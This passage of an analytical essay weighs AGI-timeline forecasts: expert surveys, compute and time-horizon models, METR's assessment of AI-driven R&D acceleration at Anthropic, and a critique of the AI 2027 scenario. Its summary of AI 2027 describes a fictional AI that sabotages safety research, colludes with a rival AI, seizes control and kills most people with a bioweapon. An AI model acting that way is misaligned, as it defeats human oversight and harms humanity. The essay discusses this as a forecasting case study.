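Even without two camps, the answers vary widely. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI and full-automation answers, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Published plots of the survey can hide this spread because they usually show a narrow band around the average curve, which indicates only how precisely the team has estimated the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

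Experts' forecasts differ partly by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at AI companies. A survey's results can therefore depend on who answers it. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that its survey probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to answer in 2023, and those who answered expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A more complete sample might therefore have produced an earlier date.

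Experts disagree even on whether AGI is still to come. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small survey that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. All 103 researchers were given the same definition of AGI, but 22% thought it already existed and 4% thought it was impossible, two answers that can't be usefully averaged.

The pooled curve is still useful to someone who can't tell which of the two invented camps is right, and she could reasonably adopt the last column as her own view. She would then prepare for a milestone that might come within a few years or might take most of the century, without giving 2050 special weight. For the real survey, Adamczewski similarly recommends quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and leaving out the median year. Instead of pooling forecasts, the Forecasting Research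 Institute sometimes reports how many people hold a view, which a pooled median can't show. Of the experts who answered both times, 38% first said the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and 53% said so nine months later.

### How the wording moves the date

HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same achievement. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The 2023 respondents nevertheless put full automation 69 years later than HLMI.

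Grace and colleagues call this surprising and don't claim to know the reason. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought specific obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

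Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while those asked for probabilities by set years put it 34 years ahead. The gap also appears in the raw answers, where the median respondent in the first group put a 50% chance 20 years away and the median respondent in the second gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally, so its published date of 2047 lies between about 2040 for the first group and about 2057 for the second.

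Wording can matter far more on questions about risk. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

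When a survey produces two dates, people who cite it choose which to report. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 wave and found seven that quoted at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and the seventh gave both.

Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says her team deliberately uses several wordings to measure and report how much they matter. She also argues that the respondents are not a self-selected group of people worried about AI. The invitations were vague about the topic, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. She says she knows of only one study that has found Karger's result, and doubts that people who write 5% mean something like one in a million.

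Grace argues more broadly that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI now or later is already guessing how fast AI will develop, and she would rather it used the guesses of thousands of informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. She concedes that experts' answers are inconsistent and that the dates are rough estimates.

That is a good reason to run surveys, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues also say, correctly, that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. This works when the errors cancel out. If the wording of a question pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, a larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the shared error.

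The survey is more reliable as a measure of change. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so wording can't explain why the HLMI date has moved from 2061 to 2042. In 2023, even the group that gave the later answer put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years in the whole 2022 survey. Researchers clearly expect HLMI sooner than they used to, but how much sooner is less certain, because a pooled date can shift a lot when a few people change their minds.

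### What respondents have to assume

Another difference between the two AI Impacts questions is that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI date is therefore a conditional forecast. A researcher who expects a world war in the 2030s has to leave the war out of her answer about tasks, but can include it in her answer about occupations. This could explain some of the 69-year gap, though it could explain most of it only if respondents expected a lot of disruption.

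It isn't clear whether the condition rules out a deliberate slowdown. A treaty that limited the training of large models would leave most of science unaffected, and its supporters wouldn't call it negative. One respondent may have excluded such a treaty as a disruption while another allowed for it, and the survey results don't show which assumption each respondent made.

AI Impacts handles this better in its questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. It counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year, and it asks respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This removes only the last decision from the forecast, because what a lab could do in 2035 will still depend on how much investors and governments let it spend before then.

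LEAP's AGI question, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, sets no condition about disruption or slowdown. The answer also depends directly on what companies and governments decide, because the AI has to be on sale. A system that met every other requirement would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition if the company that built it kept it for its own use. Metaculus members forecast a public announcement, so they also have to allow for wars, bans and companies that don't announce what they have built.

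People who answer an unconditional question are therefore forecasting politics as well as technology. Suppose two LEAP experts both think that AI could meet the definition by 2035 if companies press ahead. One expects companies to do so, while the other expects a serious accident to lead governments to hold AI back for 15 years. They will answer 2035 and 2050, and a reader will think they disagree about AI's potential, when they disagree only about whether governments will hold it back. The institute did ask its panellists separately what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which helps to explain their dates. It could separate the two kinds of disagreement more cleanly by also asking for each date on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

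## Models of what drives AI progress

Forecasters who use a causal model estimate smaller quantities, such as how much AI speeds up programmers today, and calculate from those when advanced AI will arrive, whereas survey respondents estimate the date directly. A reader who doubts the model's date can then identify which estimate they disagree with.

### From guesses to a distribution

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a very small causal model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a post for the AI Futures Project. It dates the automated coder (AC) from three inputs. The first is *coding uplift*, *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the extra speed is *u* − 1. The second input is *d*, the number of months in which that extra speed doubles. The third is *R*, the uplift at which an AC exists:

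months until AC = *d* × log₂((*R* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling of the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) every 5 months. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

The evidence for these inputs is thin. In an experiment by METR (2026), AI cut the time that newly recruited open-source developers took by about 4%, an uplift of 1.04. For developers returning from an earlier study the cut was 18%, and neither result ruled out zero. METR thought both figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to risk being told to work without it. Anthropic's staff, in a company survey in April, put their own uplift at 4 on average. Kokotajlo settled on 2. Changing one of his inputs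 at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An AC requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Disagreement about today's uplift shifts the forecast by more than two and a half years, while raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays it by only four months.

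Modellers who are unsure of an input give it a probability distribution. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the date of the milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the forecast probability that it will happen by then.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's uplift is 1.3, 2 or 4, the doubling time is 3.5, 5 or 8 months, and the requirement is 10, 20 or 40. For each quantity, the computer draws the middle value half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

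| By the end of | Runs with an AC |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% |
| 2028 | 73% |
| 2029 | 92% |
| 2030 | 98% |

The 98% follows entirely from nine invented numbers, so it does not justify great confidence. Every run eventually reaches an AC because nothing in the formula lets the growth stall. The draws are also independent. If a modeler bases both the uplift and its doubling time on the same staff survey, and the staff overestimate the uplift by more each month, both inputs will be wrong in the same direction and the true uncertainty will be wider than the table shows.

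### Anchors in the brain

The best-known early model of this kind is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an advanced AI, so Cotra based several estimates on biology. A brain might perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning to that age would take around 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of humans performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other estimates mostly fell in between, and she gave each one a weight. According to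 the AI Futures Project, the resulting median forecast was 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that the report was for bounding dates, not pinpointing them. On his reading, the argument doesn't require believing that engineers will copy the brain or evolution. If even crude and expensive training methods would become affordable within decades, anyone confident that transformative AI won't come this century needs a reason why those methods would fail. This is a sensible way to use estimates that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but it gives up most of what people wanted from the median, and the lower bound has turned out to be weak. Companies have since trained models with more than a hundred times the compute in the lifetime estimate, and most researchers don't think those models are AGI.

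Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. He kept a requirement based on the brain but divided AI research and chip design into many tasks, which AI would gradually take over. His central quantity was *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute lets AI automate more research tasks. The automated research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the loop can speed up or fade.

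With Davidson's own settings, his model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same equations with the newer data give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### A curve that fixes the answer

The AI 2027 group based its forecasts on METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain. In its original timelines model of April 2025, the milestone was a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the AC. The group gave much of its weight to a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before.

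In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main objection concerned the shape of that curve. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the doubling times form a shrinking series that adds up to 50 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The time needed for *n* doublings is

50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

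On this curve, each doubling is faster than the last, so ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44 and thirty take 48. Two forecasters may therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, and still get dates only four months apart. With a constant doubling time of five months, their dates would be 50 months apart. Once the modellers have chosen this curve and its first doubling time, today's horizon and the required horizon have little effect on the forecast.

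Titotal also extended the curve backwards and found that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly. Several other curves fitted the same few points about as well but gave very different dates. He concluded that the model's complexity made it look more rigorous than its evidence justified.

Eli Lifland, who had led the modelling, replied for the group. He acknowledged several specific errors and changed the model, but he defended the curve and the practice of using such models. The argument for the curve is that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. The AI Futures Project still makes this argument, though its current model lets users choose another shape. It also thinks that extrapolating trends has a better forecasting record than intuition alone.

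The argument shows that the trend must bend upwards at some point, if such an AI is possible. But the forecast date depends on whether the bend has begun and whether 10% is the right amount, and the argument can't establish either. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had largely conceded this. They listed two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method: nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagreed about the superexponential could get "vastly different predictions". Lifland had also allowed for unknown mistakes from the start, putting his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when the original model gave December 2028.

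### Coding, taste and explosion

The AI Futures Model replaced the original in December 2025. It takes effective compute from Davidson and benchmarks from METR, and it covers three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The modellers estimate how much effective compute an AC requires and simulate when a leading company will reach that level. Simply extending METR's line would leave out the slowdown that comes because money, chips and staff can't keep growing at today's rates, and the speedup that comes as AI increasingly helps with its own development.

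The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and it depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AC implements experiments very quickly, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so someone has to choose which experiments to run. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much the shortage of chips slows research.

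In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes the AI twice as productive at research, while the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together would take only another 18 months, though a physical limit would eventually stop them. If instead each doubling makes the AI 1.5 times as productive and the next takes twice as much research, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows until the company gets more chips. Both outcomes occur in the simulations. With Lifland's settings in December, 26% of runs went from an AC to superintelligence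 within a year.

The authors now have three ways to set the requirement for an AC. They can guess the time horizon, coding uplift or revenue it corresponds to, then extend the relevant trend to that level. Each author chooses his own weights for the three methods. They found it encouraging that the methods gave similar dates. This agreement is some reassurance that the answer doesn't depend on one odd benchmark. But the same three people chose the threshold for each method, and they already knew roughly what date they expected.

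The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". One of these guesses is the 80% time horizon an AC would need, which Kokotajlo lowered from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. His median moved by about 18 months in that update, so up to a third of the shift may have come from his impression of one model.

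In December Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, which he then moved by hand to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors and for a shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt strongly that the AC was less than five years away, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's result.

### Four revisions in a year

These are the authors' own medians after such adjustments.

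| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in the first half of 2032 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as methods |
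| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row understates the change, since an SAR comes after an AC. Before November, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

The December revision came from rethinking the equations, and the later ones mostly from new evidence. Kokotajlo's intuition was closer to his present view than the model he deferred to was. This suggests that a more elaborate model isn't necessarily more accurate, though one case can't show that his intuition is better in general.

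### METR inside Anthropic

The November revision is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

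METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a loose range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Anthropic may have understated its older models' scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

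METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also relays the caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

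Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but readers must rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

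METR's researchers don't all agree either. In July, Kwa (2026), who works there, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but noted that colleagues disagreed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Cotra, who now also works at METR, read the November assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is more cautious, calling it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold and agreeing with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

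### From twice the pace to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned METR's estimate into a forecast. They first separated AI's share of the speed-up. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 0.72, which agrees with their figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of AI causing a speed-up that large by November.

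They point out that staff would have to be much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed progress up 1.7 times, because research also needs chips. As a rough illustration, if progress depended equally on labour and computing power, so that it grew with the square root of labour, staff would have to be 2.9 times as productive. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff with the newest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By the same formula, that would speed progress up 3.5 times, which is more than METR thinks likely. Either the staff overestimate their productivity or labour matters much less than the formula assumes. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

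The group then dated the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
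| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The authors based their conditional forecast of a likely SAR in 2027 on these results and other evidence. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The methods give fairly similar results, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If the company's benchmark scores or staff surveys are misleading, several rows will be wrong for the same reason.

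The earliest date is the most doubtful. The group got it by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the remaining runs reached an SAR later.

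METR's estimate is also noisy, and its lower figure of 1.3 would leave only about 1.24 for AI. In a simplified case where the speed-up is either 1.7 or much smaller, and the August model was right to give 1.7 a 4% chance, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under the larger speed-up as under the smaller one to make the two equally probable. The evidence has so many caveats that it may not be that strong. The authors could answer that the 4% deserves little weight because it came from a faulty model, and they do think the model went wrong somewhere, though they reached no firm conclusion about where. But if the model is faulty, a filtered version of it is a poor guide to 2027. Their case is stronger if it rests on the simpler extrapolations.

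Mowshowitz accepts most of the evidence but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 below 50%. In thezvi, he argues that the METR report should have surprised nobody, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks people who moved their dates sharply were correcting earlier mistakes, and that some were now overreacting. He adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates change the date a lot. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

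Part of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project may come from its forecast's assumption that there is no deliberate slowdown. His 2027 figure doesn't assume this, and he mentions that companies or governments might act.

### Whose uncertainty it is

In August, before METR's report, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each gave an 80% interval for the AC, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three have the same employer and used the same model and data, but the end dates of their intervals span about 40 years because they chose different inputs and adjusted differently for what the model leaves out.

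A distribution of this kind describes how uncertain the modellers are about their assumptions. The simulation calculates what those assumptions imply, which is hard to do in one's head, but running it ten thousand times adds no evidence about AI. The width of the distribution also doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong. Kokotajlo's under-4% tail depended on his settings, and three months later the authors were looking for the fault in the model.

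The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the small uplift model, the forecast depends far more on today's uplift than on the exact requirement, so a controlled trial with programmers inside an AI company would narrow it more than further argument about what counts as an AC. For the step from an AC to an SAR, the most valuable evidence would be a measurement of research taste. For instance, AI and human researchers could pick experiments from the same list, and all the experiments could then be run. Only AI companies can do either study on their best models, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that they may not publish the results.

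## One detailed scenario: AI 2027

The timelines model that titotal criticised was a supplement to a story that got most of the attention. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows the development of AI from mid-2025 to 2030, going month by month through 2027. It is detailed enough to say that 50 government officials have access to the leading company's most secret project that year. Some readers took the story as a prediction and others as science fiction. The authors meant something in between, which they explained in several places and not always in the same way.

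### The story and its two endings

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, the leading American AI developer, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they make its software research 1.5 times as fast. A year later they are close to fully automating coding, and China steals the weights of the best model, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenBrain can't slow down much without losing its lead to China. Its AI takes over the research on its successors, and by December 2027 the company has AI that is far better than the best humans at every mental task.

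During that year, OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI has goals of its own and is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. One of them quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits here.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to carry on. The AI passes its own goals on to its successor, spreads through the government and the economy, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that appears to secure peace but serves only the two AIs. It spends 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories, until it no longer needs people, and in 2030 it kills almost all of them with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, which works even though nobody has time to make sure that it will.

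In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland described how the team wrote AI 2027. He produced a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and others joined later. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the one up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. More than 100 people gave feedback. Scott Alexander, a volunteer on the project, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

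The team wrote the race ending first and considered it the more likely of the two. They added the second ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

The happier ending was harder to write. The team tried for a while to find a version in which people would survive even if two or three months were too short to make the AI safe. They couldn't think of a believable way for the United States and China to allow more time, so the published version depends on luck. Lifland considers this a useful discovery, and the team could not have made it from a probability distribution over dates. But it shows only that a few people couldn't think of a way, and a diplomat might have found one.

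### What the authors claimed

The website's introduction describes AI 2027 in several ways. The last row below comes from a note the authors added in November 2025.

| Wording | What it refers to | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "We predict" | Superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did | Single-outcome prediction |
| "our best guess" | What that might look like | Scenario, close to the mode |
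| "one of many possible futures" | The particular events described | Scenario with a low probability |
| "Our goal is predictive accuracy" | Why they wrote it | Aim of the work |
| "our modal (most likely) year" | 2027 | Mode, with later medians |

AI 2027's prediction about the next decade is much broader than its story. The prediction could come true even if superhuman AI arrived in 2032, China committed no theft and no committee was formed.

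A best guess can also be one of many possible futures. If a hundred futures are possible, and one has a 3% chance while the others have about 1% each, that one is the best guess even though it is 97% likely to be wrong.

*AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation, then adds, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In its *Footnotes* to the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that it is not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hopes that none of the scenario happens. However, someone who reads only the sentence about accuracy will reasonably conclude that the group expects events to go this way.

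At launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* stated in its first footnote that its authors' medians for AGI were "somewhat longer" than the story's date and that the story was "something like our mode". The downloadable edition has a plainer warning near the beginning that "much of this is guesswork". But a footnote is a poor place for the most important fact about a forecast, and neither caveat gives a number.

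Lifland explained on the podcast that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as when AI would automate research, whether it would turn against people and how far governments would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. Then they had to fill in the rest. Nobody can say what goals a future AI would have, but the story needed some, so they chose a set that Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They also specified the type of contract between the Pentagon and OpenBrain, but said in a footnote that they weren't at all confident about it.

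The AI 2027 team couldn't simply choose the most likely event at every step, because the resulting future would be too smooth. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Always choosing the most likely event would exclude anything strange, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two-thirds. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, but he knew that critics would have seized on each one.

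### The year in the title

When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's record of its members' old forecasts. Lifland's was 2038, so he was drafting a scenario in which AGI arrived about eleven years before his median. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to 2031.

The year in the story stayed the same. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that it would be "annoying to change". On the podcast, Lifland said that shifting the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. This is understandable with a nearly finished draft, but it means that the well-known date stayed partly to avoid rewriting.

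Alexander also suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things move faster than in about 80% of possible futures. Lifland later put it at about the same point in his own forecast. This can be consistent with calling 2027 the most likely year, because most of a forecast's probability can fall after its most likely year. In the invented lognormal example, about three-quarters of the possibilities came after the mode.

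The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters shouldn't lead with any single year. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of those experts have wide distributions themselves.

His main example is Kokotajlo. In the distribution Ord reproduces, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, the mode is 2028 but there is only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits the same distribution by American presidential terms:

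| When it arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The one after | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who hears "2030" and prepares only for the next term ignores almost two-thirds of the probability. She will also have prepared for the wrong conditions if AI comes late, because by 2035 the leading companies could be different, China's chip industry could be stronger, and the public could feel very differently about AI. Some worthwhile projects, such as founding a research field, are useful only if AI takes that long to arrive.

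Ord also worries about what happens when the named year passes. He writes that forecasters may mean the year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. The New York Times did something similar within weeks of publication, when it ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

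A detailed scenario is easier to check than a broad forecast like Ord's, and it describes how AI would arrive, which his forecast does not. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years ahead. That range may well be the honest answer, but almost any date between 2029 and 2126 would be consistent with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often too vague to argue with. If forecasters and their opponents both commit to particulars, people can check years later who was right. Kokotajlo's team also found that having to write out a complete scenario made them notice questions they had missed.

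Some predictions in "AI 2027" are easy to check. It forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The later and more important claims are harder to judge. The authors considered many details unlikely from the start, so a reader can't learn much if one fails without knowing what probability they gave it.

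The story has also drawn less scrutiny than its authors wanted. They offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland says the entries weren't as exciting as he had hoped. The criticism he found most useful came from two readers, titotal and Peter Johnson, but it was about the timelines model and didn't depend on the story.

In the *Broad Timelines* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to set the story in the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One of the scenario's authors replied that using the most likely year is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is transparent about it. AI 2027 meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because its authors admit that they didn't report their medians prominently.

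Another commenter compared the scenario to planning a project. Someone who expects a project to take six months may list steps that add up to only four, because each possible delay is unlikely on its own and she leaves them all out. For the same reason, events in a scenario written step by step will tend to happen too quickly.

Another argument for the early date is that people should hear about a serious danger even if it will probably come later. One of Ord's own examples supports this. A mayor who learns that the volcano next to her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't. A scenario at the 80th percentile for speed implies about the same chance that AI will develop at least that fast, so preparing for it is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable for the town to hold an eruption drill.

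The scenario didn't need a year in its title. It could have opened with a sentence like the one Ord suggests for ordinary people, that leading forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Lifland now says the name made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, and Kokotajlo has said that in hindsight "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

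### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. He said that his forecast had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out and was now a bit later still, at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as an admission that the group had got it wrong, and wrote that policymakers and investors had been building on a fantasy.

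Kokotajlo had changed his mind, moving his median by about two years in seven months. But "postponed" wrongly suggests that he had scheduled the event for 2027. The authors added their note about modes and medians to the website that month and published their longer clarification in January, after more headlines about a delay.

Marcus expressed more certainty than the people he was criticising. He wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". This prediction allows for only one outcome, while Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of AGI arriving in that period. Marcus also said Kokotajlo agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was barely true, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, and by April 2026 he and Lifland had both moved their dates earlier.

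Marcus's older criticism of the scenario is better. When the scenario came out, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said the future was very unlikely to go exactly as described. Its authors would agree, as would anyone who has written a detailed scenario. A story in which AI stalls in 2026, two companies go bankrupt and investors move on to robotics would also be very unlikely to come true in every detail. So the low probability of the whole story doesn't support Marcus's own expectations over Kokotajlo's. That low probability does matter if readers think the story is likely, and Marcus thought they would, because its authors' "science fiction chops" drew attention away from thin arguments.

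### Why detail convinces

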